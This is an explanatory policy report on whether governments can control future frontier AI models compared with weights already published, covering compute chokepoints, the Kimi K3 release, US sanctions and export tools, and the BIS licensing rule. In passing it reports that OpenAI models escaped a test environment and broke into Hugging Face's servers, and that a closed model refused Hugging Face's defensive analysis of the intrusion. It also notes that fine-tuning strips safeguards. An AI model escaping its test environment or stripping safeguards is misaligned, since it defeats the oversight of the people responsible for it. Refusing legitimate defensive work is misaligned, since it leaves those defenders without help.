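# Controlling future frontier AI models compared with controlling weights already published

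## Model weights and the points at which a government can act

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and an architecture, which specifies how a computer combines them. Anyone who has both can run the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and let people use the model over the internet. Others publish the weights, so anyone can download, change and share them.

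A government that wants to limit what powerful models can do, or who can use them, cannot recall published weights once strangers have copied them. A model that nobody has trained yet still depends on scarce chips, a data centre, training data and a developer who can be located, and a government can often reach at least one of these. Rules for future models may therefore work where rules for published weights fail, but this needs checking stage by stage, because some developers are outside a given government's reach and some future models will also be published.

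### Weights, training and access

These models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is called a weight. During training, the developer feeds the network examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly whenever the output is wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, the first and most computationally intensive stage, pre-training, processes billions or trillions of examples on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips over weeks or months. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

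Fine-tuning and running a model take fewer resources than the initial training. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, such as radiological images for a model that will assist radiologists. Developers also use it to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone else who holds the weights can use it to remove those refusals. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, fine-tuning on a few dozen examples takes only minutes to overcome even safeguards designed to resist tampering. Running a model, which engineers call inference, means computing an output from weights that no longer change. This also takes chips, but the number varies enormously. Some open-weight models need specialised hardware and others fit on a personal device, as Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI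 Safety*.

With hosted access, users send requests to the developer's servers and get answers back. The developer can read the requests, refuse some of them, close an account or replace the model overnight. With an open-weight release, users have the weights themselves, and the developer can't see how they use them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) treats "open-weight" as a narrower term than "open source", because most open-weight releases leave out the training data and much of the code. Someone who downloads the weights can therefore run and alter the model, but can't repeat the training that produced it, and the release doesn't give them the means to make next year's model from scratch.

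Capabilities also spread from hosted models, though more slowly than from published weights, through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers have produced highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading one. Because distillation copies an existing model, it can spread a capability quickly without advancing the frontier.

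### From chip factory to strangers' computers

A model passes through seven stages, and the number of people a government would have to deal with changes at each one.

| Stage | Who holds it | How many holders | Can anyone count it? | Can a decision be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Makers, then buyers | Few makers, more buyers | Yes, they are physical goods | Sales can stop and restart; shipped chips are hard to recover |
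| Data centre | The developer or a company renting out compute | Few at frontier scale | Mostly, by size and power use | Yes, the owner can cut off a customer and readmit it |
| Training data | Raw text: almost everyone. Cleaned dataset: the developer | Many for the raw text | Poorly | Freely before training; afterwards only by more training |
| Training run | The developer | Usually one | Yes, in chips and hours | Yes, a halted run can resume |
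| Finished weights, unreleased | The developer | One, barring theft | Yes | Yes, the developer can release later or never |
| Hosted release | The developer and licensed providers | One or a few | Yes, every request crosses their servers | Yes, in both directions |
| Published weights and their copies | Whoever downloads them | Unknown and growing | Downloads partly, copies no | No |

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) did much to create interest in controlling AI through chips. It bases its argument on four properties. Large-scale training is detectable, since it often needs thousands of chips in one building that uses a lot of power. Chips are excludable, meaning that a seller can keep them from a particular buyer. Compute is easy to measure. A small number of companies dominate several steps of the supply chain, including chip design, fabrication and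 the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the circuits. According to the paper, data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to keep from anyone.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes an ambitious approach in which governments would account for nearly all AI chips and verify that they were not being used for dangerous development. Governments could then be confident that no such development was hidden, but accounting for nearly all chips would be demanding. Developers have also learned to spread training over several data centres, which makes a training run harder to spot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists this among the reasons why many projects now depend less on one large facility.

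The stage in the middle of the table involves the fewest parties. While a model is in training, and until it is released, one company typically holds the only working version, unless someone steals it. The same assessment found no confirmed, publicly documented case of stolen model weights as of December 2025, but it also cites research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers. A thief would have none of the developer's legal or commercial reasons for caution.

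The developer then chooses how to release the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old version. OpenAI also published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face when Casper and colleagues wrote. If someone had found a comparable fault in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could have published a better version and asked people to switch, but it could not have withdrawn the copies people had already downloaded.

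Those 3 million monthly downloads don't measure the number of copies either, because one download may sit unused on a disk or be used to make a hundred altered versions, and nobody has to report which. Researchers are working on ways to trace the versions derived from a model, such as hidden marks in the weights, but the UK AI Security Institute expects that people can get around these methods with some effort.

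*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, notes that a closed model can be opened later but an open one cannot be closed. Developers can at least delay publication by releasing a model in stages, and they can still withhold the weights until the last stage. Z.ai gave its model GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners first, then offered hosted access more widely, and published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations.

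### Four tests of enforceability

"Enforceable" can mean several things, and people who disagree about AI controls often have different ones in mind. A useful working definition has four parts:

1. Someone can detect a breach.
2. The government can order somebody to act who is able to do so.
3. Obedience changes what other people can do.
4. Evasion costs more than it gains.

A ban on possessing a particular set of published weights would be hard to enforce. People can run the weights on a machine with no internet connection, so most breaches would go undetected. The government can give orders to the websites that offer the file, but it doesn't know who already has it. Deleting one copy doesn't affect the others, and evading the ban takes little more than the disk space to store the file. Private licence terms are also hard to enforce. As evidence, Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use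 of Meta's open-weight models in Chinese military work, even though Meta's terms prohibited military use.

An order to halt a large training run looks much better. The run occupies a building full of chips, one company controls it, and anyone who wanted to continue in secret would have to assemble thousands of chips without being noticed. The order is weakest on the requirement that obedience change what others can do, which is the test to watch for controls on future models. If a rival elsewhere finishes an equivalent model three months later, the order has only delayed such a model by three months, even though the halted company obeyed it fully. An order to switch off a hosted model has the same weakness, since its users may have access to a comparable open-weight model.

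### Whose models?

People who argue about "controlling open models" tend to treat three targets as one: weights already published, future models developed within a government's jurisdiction, and future models developed abroad. A policy can work well on one target and have no effect on another.

The weights of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, are already published, as are those of GLM 5.3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. Hedlin points out that most capable open-weight models are, like these, Chinese. The US government can give direct orders to American developers, but the next strong open-weight model will probably come from a developer in Beijing or Hangzhou, over whom it has only indirect leverage, such as the supply of chips. The Chinese government has direct authority over developers there but has not decided how to use it. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight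 Models?*, interprets a July 2026 speech by Xi Jinping as giving weight to both openness and "security and controllability", without settling the balance between them. The same month, Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, described both governments as signalling plans to rein in open-weight models.

American law treats an open-weight model as a future model until its developer publishes the weights, and as published weights from then on. MacCarthy (2026) reports in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that in August 2026 Meta was planning to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, a successor to a model it had kept closed. A control on a future open-weight model therefore expires at publication, and the government has to get whatever it wants from the developer (tests, changes to the training data, a decision not to publish) before then.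 Tse and colleagues reach much the same conclusion about developers' protective measures, which have to take effect before release or keep working in copies that nobody supervises.

### Monitoring, chokepoints and bans

The US government considered restricting open weights well before the disputes of 2026. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 led the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications, to ask for public comment, and the agency received 332 replies. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) concluded that the evidence could not establish either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It advised the government to collect evidence of risks, measure how long open models took to match the capabilities of closed ones, and be ready to restrict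 access if the danger grew.

NTIA acknowledged that, under its own advice, evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after somebody had developed or released a model with the dangerous capability. Once the weights are published, a restriction comes too late. *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a chapter of the same NTIA study, lists drawbacks of restrictions, including that if other capable countries kept publishing weights, the risks would persist whatever the United States did. Restrictions could also slow safety research and drive talent to more permissive countries.

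By 2026 the argument had moved on to which controls could work at all. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control once weights are public. Khawam argues that export controls can still work, "but only at the right chokepoints". On this view, success depends on the stage at which a government acts, but it remains unclear at how many of those stages a single government can act.

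Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, argue that denying access to technology does not keep the United States ahead. They wrote shortly after the June 2026 order that led Anthropic to switch off two hosted models, and they cite the earlier chip rules as a warning. Over three years of tightening restrictions, the gap to Chinese developers narrowed, and Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 percent of traffic on the model-routing service OpenRouter to roughly 61 percent of usage among its top models. The usage figures reflect customers' choices, which depend heavily on price, and the narrowing gap doesn't show how fast it would have narrowed without the rules. But the authors are right to judge controls by whether they keep the United States ahead, because a company can fully obey an export order while its foreign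 customers move to a model that the order doesn't cover.

MacCarthy argues that governments can still control published weights. People get them from platforms like Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and a US ban can reach those companies. A ban would not stop everyone, but MacCarthy points out that governments enforce laws against guns and child pornography even though those laws don't stop every offender. In MacCarthy's view, the main gap is facilities and users outside US jurisdiction, which calls for cooperation with China.

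The effect of such a ban would depend heavily on the model's size. Large, heavily used models are more likely to rely on commercial data centres, as NTIA observed, and so are more exposed to legal orders, whereas a model small enough to run on a laptop needs no cloud company. Weights can also be distributed without a platform. The French company Mistral AI released Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central operator that a government could order to stop. Removing a model from the big platforms significantly hinders casual misusers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but motivated ones can still find copies elsewhere. Those still able to evade a ban on the largest models would mostly be organisations with their own chips and engineers, and the ones that worry governments most are often abroad.

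## Weights already published: the case of Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot AI opened Kimi K3 to users of its app and paid online service. It promised in its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* to publish the full weights by 27 July, and it did so on that day. For those eleven days the model was finished but only Moonshot held the weights, so a government with authority over the company could still have stopped the release. American officials knew the weights were coming and by what date, but US regulators cannot directly control a Chinese laboratory's release, as Axios pointed out in *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). They could only threaten the company and its American users.

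Kimi K3 caused concern because it was cheap and nearly as good as the American models. In Moonshot's own tests, it scored below Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then the strongest closed models, and above every other model compared. On 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) described signs that the administration might ban the most advanced Chinese models. Officials had considered four similar measures in 2025, but colleagues who feared stifling innovation blocked them all. Some of those colleagues had since left.

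On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling K3 from an Anthropic model and of using restricted chips. Moonshot denies the distillation, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*. A few hours later Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, said that "open source is not open season on American IP" and raised the possibility of sanctions and Entity List designations (Stout, *Open Models, Closed Minds*, 2026). The next day the American and British government testing institutes published a joint evaluation that placed K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks significantly below that of other frontier models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). The urgency in Washington therefore owed more to competition and alleged theft than to the threat of cyberattacks using K3.

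The threats didn't delay the release. From 27 July, developers anywhere, including the United States, could copy, modify and distribute K3, as Feng (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*. Five hosting companies (Fireworks, Together AI, Nebius, Baseten and DigitalOcean) had it ready to run the same day, according to 张 (2026) in *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型，实则最低入场券200万*.

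### The industry letter and Amodei's reply

By then much of the American industry had publicly opposed a ban. On 24 July Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, shared an open letter in his first post on X (Fortune, 2026). The letter began with 25 signatories, including Microsoft and Meta, and 张 counted 133 by 28 July, after OpenAI and Google had joined. The text, published on Microsoft's website as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), does not mention China.

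The signatories argue that open weights let startups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without training one or paying frontier prices for every task. They expect open weights to increase competition among developers, cloud companies and chipmakers, which would lower prices. They say customers can also keep their data private, adapt the model and avoid depending on one supplier. The signatories concede that developers cannot control weights after releasing them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They still oppose prohibition because attackers already use advanced AI and defenders need comparably strong models to find and repair weaknesses. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They ask the US government to widen access to compute, invest in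 shared datasets and tests, and avoid "premature restrictions". They want targeted laws against unlawful copying from closed models, without restrictions on ordinary distillation.

Many of the signatories would lose money under a ban. All five companies that had K3 ready on release day signed, and Nvidia sells the chips that such models run on. But a good example supports their point about defenders. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open weights. Hugging Face tried to analyse the intrusion with a closed American model, but the model refused because the requests looked like hacking. According to Just Security, the company then did the analysis on its own machines with GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. A ban on corporate use would have taken that option away. The incident shows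 that a closed model's safeguards can hinder defenders, but one incident can't settle whether open models help defenders more than attackers.

Anthropic did not sign. On 27 July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a statement on the company's website. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities were a public good. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them for permanent military superiority or repression. This fear applies whether or not the government publishes the weights, and the most dangerous model may be one it trains in secret for its army. His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will have serious alignment problems. Here he considers open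 weights potentially riskier, because guardrails and monitoring are hard to apply to them and nobody can withdraw them.

Amodei makes three proposals:

1. Sell China no powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and crack down on smuggling and other workarounds.
2. Crack down on industrial-scale distillation, which lets Chinese developers build better models than their chips would otherwise allow.
3. Require safety tests, before release, of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with small developers' weaker models exempt. To be effective the tests would have to be global, so China would have to agree.

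Amodei accepts much of the letter but disputes that broad access necessarily favours defenders. His counterexample is biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years even when everything goes well.

The first proposal applies to a model's training, the second to its training data and the third to its release. All three apply before the weights are public, so none would affect K3 after 27 July, and Amodei doesn't suggest otherwise. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* treats the distillation proposal as an indirect way to eliminate Anthropic's main open competitors, since officials could use unproven accusations of copying to ban Chinese models. Amodei doesn't specify the "policy interventions" he wants against distillation, which leaves room for that suspicion. But the statement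 explicitly says that banning American businesses from using these models would do nothing about misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them.

### What each American power reaches

Bessent had named two legal tools, and officials or commentators have proposed several more. They differ mainly in who would receive the order.

The Entity List restricts what people may supply to a foreign company. If the Commerce Department listed Moonshot, sellers would often need a licence before sending it American goods, software or technology. On 24 July, Uren thought the administration seemed certain to list some Chinese companies. Stout points out that the list restricts exports to the listed company, so an American can still download a public model from it. Published software also generally falls outside the export rules. One of Axios' sources nevertheless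 said that listing Chinese laboratories would effectively cut off American access to their models.

Zhipu, which develops the GLM models and now trades as Z.ai, is on the Entity List but continues to publish weights. The American coding platforms Cursor and Windsurf have built Zhipu's models into their products, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. Adding Moonshot to the list could make it harder for the company to train its next model, but the published copies of K3 don't depend on anything American exporters supply to Moonshot.

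Sanctions would rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the president declare a national emergency over a foreign threat and then block transactions with foreign companies or freeze their property. Sanctions on Moonshot could stop Americans from paying for its hosted service or signing contracts with it. But the act exempts informational materials. Congress added this exemption in 1988, with books and films in mind, and widened it in 1994 to cover any format or medium of transmission. Stout notes that courts relied on it when they blocked parts of the first Trump administration's TikTok restrictions in 2020. Anyone who challenged a ban on a free model file would cite those rulings.

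The parallel is imperfect because the TikTok cases concerned videos and messages that people exchanged. A court would have to decide whether a file of numbers for a computer to run is information in the same sense. Congress could also pass a new law without the exemption, as it did for TikTok in 2024, but opponents could still challenge that law on free-speech grounds.

K3's licence makes sanctions more useful than they would be against most open models. Just Security explains that any company that sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million over 12 months must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Sanctions could forbid large American hosts from signing that agreement. Small hosts and companies that run K3 for their own purposes do not need an agreement under this clause.

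The Commerce Department can also restrict information technology from foreign adversaries, under a programme called Information and Communications Technology and Services. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* identifies two precedents. In June 2024 the department banned the products of the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky, because Russian law could compel the company to help the intelligence services. In January 2025 it banned a whole category of products, connected-car technology from companies under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. A similar order could bar American firms from hosting Chinese models or sending traffic to servers in China. The programme's authority comes from IEEPA, so a company could invoke the same exemption against it, but Stout expects restrictions on services and transactions to have the best chance in court.

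The Kaspersky order stopped sales and updates but let people keep using copies they already had. Antivirus software loses much of its value without updates to detect new viruses. Weights don't depend on updates in this way. A copy of K3 from July 2026 will give answers of the same quality in 2030, although newer models will probably be better by then.

A procurement ban avoids most of these legal difficulties. According to Semafor, Senator Tom Cotton has urged the Commerce Secretary to bar government agencies and contractors from using Chinese models, arguing that the weights may contain backdoors and that audits provide limited assurance. The Atlantic Council says the government has ample freedom to decide what it buys, and can do so without stopping private companies from running public weights. Such a ban could affect many private companies because it would cover contractors, but a company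 with no federal business could ignore it.

Liability rules would affect companies that host the model for others. In 2025 the White House considered an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Hosts currently tend to disclaim this responsibility. Microsoft says in its documentation that it has not evaluated models it doesn't sell directly, including the Chinese ones, and it leaves risk assessment to the customer. Few hosts would guarantee the security of a model that someone else trained, so such an order could end most American hosting of Chinese models without formally banning it. The order would not apply to a company running the model on its own hardware.

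Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* favors a complaint to the International Trade Commission, which can block imports that infringe intellectual property. But a federal appeals court ruled in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* in 2015 that the commission's power over imported articles doesn't cover data sent electronically, and people obtain weights by downloading them.

All these tools depend on an identifiable party still doing something an order can forbid, such as selling, paying or renting out servers. Someone who has already downloaded the weights may need no seller, payment or rented server. Airbnb and DoorDash both run Chinese models, and both told congressional investigators that they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none of them, as IANS reported in *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Sanctions therefore had no payment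 to block. An order could still forbid these companies from using the models, and they would probably obey, but they would have to delete the files themselves, and nobody could easily check that they had.

### The LLaMA leak of 2023

Meta had already tried to recall weights, in more favourable circumstances. In February 2023 it announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters (essentially the individual weights). Meta sent the weights only to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to them on the forum 4chan.

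Meta sent takedown requests under American copyright law. In response, GitHub, the largest website for sharing code, removed llama-dl, a popular project containing a script for downloading the weights. The takedowns made the files harder to find on mainstream sites and warned businesses not to use them, but the weights were still available from everyone sharing the torrent. Within weeks the programmer Georgi Gerganov had published free software that ran the smaller versions on a laptop, and in July 2023 Meta published the successor, Llama 2, for commercial use.

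Unlike Meta, which wanted its files back and could assert rights over them, Moonshot wants K3 to spread. No rights holder would therefore send takedown requests, and the US government would need another legal basis for each removal.

### How much memory a model needs

The LLaMA weights escaped so easily partly because they were small. To run at a useful speed, a model's weights have to fit in fast memory, and the amount they need is simple to calculate. Multiply the number of parameters by the number of bits used to store each one, then divide by eight to get bytes. For a model with 750 billion parameters at 4 bits each:

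750 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 375 billion bytes, or 375 GB.

An ordinary laptop has perhaps 16 or 32 GB. In practice a model of this size needs a server, or an exceptionally expensive workstation.

K3 is nearly four times larger, with 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, these would take 1.4 terabytes, but the download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026) because the file also holds scaling factors and stores some weights more precisely. A user on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page calculated that the minimum Nvidia hardware is eight of the company's newest accelerators, the chips that run AI models, with 288 GB of memory each. Together they hold about 2.3 terabytes, enough for the weights and the working memory each conversation uses. Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators, according to *Kimi K3开源最大的好处，不是给你下载来用* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿.

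K3 uses only a small part of its network at each step. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports that most of the network is divided into 896 "experts" and that the model selects 16 of them for each fragment of text, so about 104 billion parameters are active. This greatly reduces computation but barely reduces the memory needed, because the next fragment may use different experts and all of them must be readily available. 爱范儿 calculated that 25 Mac mini computers with 64 GB of memory each could just about hold the weights, but doubted that they could run the model at a usable speed because the connections between them are too slow.

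Most people who want to use K3 must rent machines or send requests to a host, and a government can give orders to hosts in its own territory. Small models can run without a host. When DeepSeek published its 671-billion-parameter R1 model in January 2025, it also released distilled versions with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, the 14-billion-parameter version needs 7 GB of memory, so a single Mac mini can run it. Moonshot published no small versions of K3, although anyone who can run K3 could train a smaller model on its outputs.

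### Whom a ban on corporate use would stop

MacCarthy opposes banning open models as a class and would ban only those that fail a safety assessment. MacCarthy thinks such a ban would drive dangerous models underground, where ordinary companies and users would find them as unattractive as anything else on the dark web. For a model as large as K3, this is more plausible than opponents of bans acknowledge, because a hobbyist can't run it at home and a small criminal group would have to rent an expensive cluster from somebody.

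Some customers would still get around the ban. A company that rents out bare machines doesn't necessarily know which model a customer loads on them, and the customer can rename or fine-tune it first. Foreign hosts would also remain available. Alibaba's cloud division and Huawei had adapted their own chips to run K3 by 28 July, according to Feng.

How much these leaks matter depends on what the ban is for. Two US House committees, the Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, have made the fullest case for concern about companies that use Chinese models. They wrote to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, in April 2026 and added DoorDash in July, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026). Their report of 20 November (House Homeland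 Security Committee, 2026) describes companies adopting these models because they are inexpensive, customisable and competitive. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises some 250,000 support cases and calls. IANS reported that DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models on which it spent at least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs.

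Running the models on American servers greatly reduces the risk that data will flow to China. The committees' remaining worries are dependence on developers who answer to Beijing and flaws that ordinary tests may miss. There is some evidence of such flaws. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 became up to 50% more likely to write severely insecure code when the prompt touched on topics that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. A ban on corporate use would work reasonably well against dangers like these, because the companies running the models are the ones at risk, and they have auditors, lawyers and a known address.

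Such a ban would become more expensive the longer the government waited. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, summarises the committees as warning that removing the models later would take several years and billions of dollars. In the report's foreword, those figures refer to removing telecom equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, for which Congress funded a $5 billion programme. The foreword estimates that replacing AI models would take months of work, and DoorDash estimated six months for one model embedded in a larger system. Replacing them across the economy could still take years, since a model can pass from product to product under new names and many firms won't know that they have one.

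The committees therefore want companies to keep an inventory of the AI components in their products. They would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, but they do not ask for a general ban. The administration has considered a lighter measure that would require companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Officials discussed it as a way to discourage use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing, according to a Reuters story that ChinaTechNews carried as *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).

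A ban on corporate use does much less to stop attackers. In September 2026 an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits by itself, about as well as Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee says that removing the Zhipu model's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing. It also cites a series of breaches at South Korean banks in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A rule about which models American companies may deploy would not have applied to that attacker, unless the attacker was using an American company's servers.

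## Why licence rules for model weights exempt published ones

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) eighteen months before Moonshot published Kimi K3. The framework was the first American rule to require companies to get a licence before sending model weights abroad. It covered only weights that a developer kept private, so nobody needed a licence for a published model, however capable it was.

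BIS gave practical reasons for this exemption, most of which depended on open models being weaker than closed ones in January 2025. Other reasons come from export law and the constitutional protection of speech, and these would still apply if open models became as strong.

### What the rule covered

The US Commerce Control List sets the licence requirements for exporting particular goods, software and technology. BIS added entry 4E091 for the "parameters" of any AI model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations (single arithmetic steps, such as an addition or a multiplication). A company would generally need a licence to send such weights to another country. BIS would normally grant one for 18 allied destinations, including Germany, Japan and Taiwan, and refuse one for the rest of the world. An exception allowed companies based in the United States or an allied destination to keep weights in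 most other countries without a licence if they met security conditions, but it excluded China and other countries under a US arms embargo.

The rule also applied to weights trained abroad if the developer had used advanced chips made with American technology. A developer in Dubai or Beijing could therefore have needed American permission to send its own unpublished weights to a third country. Foreigners could still use hosted models, because the rule added no restrictions on access over the internet.

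BIS chose training compute as its measure because a model's performance depends heavily on it, and because developers set a compute budget before training, so they would know in advance whether a model needed a licence. BIS put the threshold at 10²⁶ operations because weaker models were already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers, so licences for them would have achieved nothing. Government experts expected the next generation of models to make dangerous activities significantly easier. BIS justified the strict licensing policy by arguing that, after a single leak, a terrorist group that obtained the weights might keep the model's full capabilities permanently.

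The entry's technical notes explain how to count. In an ordinary network, where every weight takes part in every calculation, each training example costs two operations per weight on the way forward through the network. It costs four more on the way back, when the algorithm works out how to adjust the weights. For N weights and D examples:

training operations = 6 × N × D

Training a model with 500 billion weights on 35 trillion fragments of text would take 1.05 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the threshold. For a model like K3, only the 104 billion weights active for each fragment count towards the total, so it would reach the threshold only after about 160 trillion fragments. A developer can therefore build a very large model of this type and stay well below the threshold.

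Fine-tuning counted towards the total, and BIS also covered distillation. If more than ten percent of a model's training used unpublished data generated by a single other model, the developer had to add the operations spent on generating that data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add all the operations used to train it. A small model trained largely on the outputs of a closed frontier model could therefore need a licence, even if its own training used little compute, unless its developer published the weights.

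### Why BIS left out open models

In January 2025 BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It judged the best open models to be weaker than the best closed ones, partly because their developers had used less compute and partly because the closed laboratories kept their better methods secret. It also concluded that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks "for now". Independent researchers could study safety and develop defences against cyberattacks, governments could examine the models, and small companies could build products that the large laboratories had no expertise in, such as translation software.

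BIS cited NTIA's 2024 study and promised to keep monitoring the risks. NTIA had recommended comparing those risks with specified thresholds, but BIS set no threshold at which the exemption would end. By the summer of 2026, K3 was close to the best closed models, so the argument that open models were weaker had become much less convincing. Open models still had benefits, as Hugging Face found after its break-in, but the risk had grown.

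The entry exempts models derived from published ones if the additional training used no more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, or a quarter of the compute needed to match the best published model, whichever is higher. Without this exemption, a hospital that fine-tuned a very large open model could have needed a licence to share the result with a foreign partner. The limit prevents a developer from privately training a small open model with enormous amounts of compute and claiming the exemption. BIS's explanation at the front of the rule gives the fixed limit as 2 × 10²⁵, but the entry is the legal text, and its figure is exactly a quarter of 10²⁶.

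### How an open release frees closed models

Closed models weaker than the best open one were exempt as well. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal their weights when better ones were free to download. A new open release could therefore remove licence requirements from weaker closed models.

To apply this exemption, someone has to identify the most capable published model, using a combination of widely used benchmarks. They then estimate how many operations a developer would need to train an equally capable model by the most efficient published methods. A closed model trained with fewer operations needs no licence. The estimate can rise when a better open model appears, but under the rule it can't fall when training becomes more efficient. In effect, the threshold for closed models is 10²⁶ operations or this estimate, whichever is higher.

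The following figures are invented to show the effect on a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations.

| Operations needed to match the best open model | Threshold for closed models | Does the closed model need a licence? | Extra training allowed on an open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | Yes | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Yes | 3.75 × 10²⁵ |
| 4 × 10²⁶ | 4 × 10²⁶ | No | 10²⁶ |

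The publisher's nationality makes no difference. If BIS had been enforcing the rule in July 2026, Moonshot's release of K3 could have let American companies export, without a licence, closed models that had needed one the day before, and the US government would have had no say. Only models trained with more compute than it takes to match K3 would still have needed a licence, and each stronger open release would have exempted more of them.

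The comparison also has a technical weakness, because BIS describes the exemption as covering closed models "less powerful" than the best open one, but the entry compares training operations. BIS said the closed laboratories had better secret methods, so one of them could build a stronger model than any open one with less compute than the estimate, and export it freely. A model that was mediocre overall but unusually good at designing viruses, for example, could also qualify, since the benchmarks are averaged across many subjects.

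### A rule nobody enforced

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department under President Trump announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later. The government's regulatory agenda had described the plan as rescinding "portions" of the January 2025 framework, so it is unclear whether 4E091 would have remained.

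Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether Commerce had followed the proper procedure. GAO's 12 May decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), found that Commerce had not completed the rescission and that the rule was still legally in effect. It also found that the decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule that Commerce had to submit to Congress.

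As of that date, entry 4E091 was still law, but officials had instructions to ignore it. A later administration could withdraw those instructions without writing a new rule. The episode provides no evidence of how well licences for weights work, because BIS never made companies comply.

### The published exclusion

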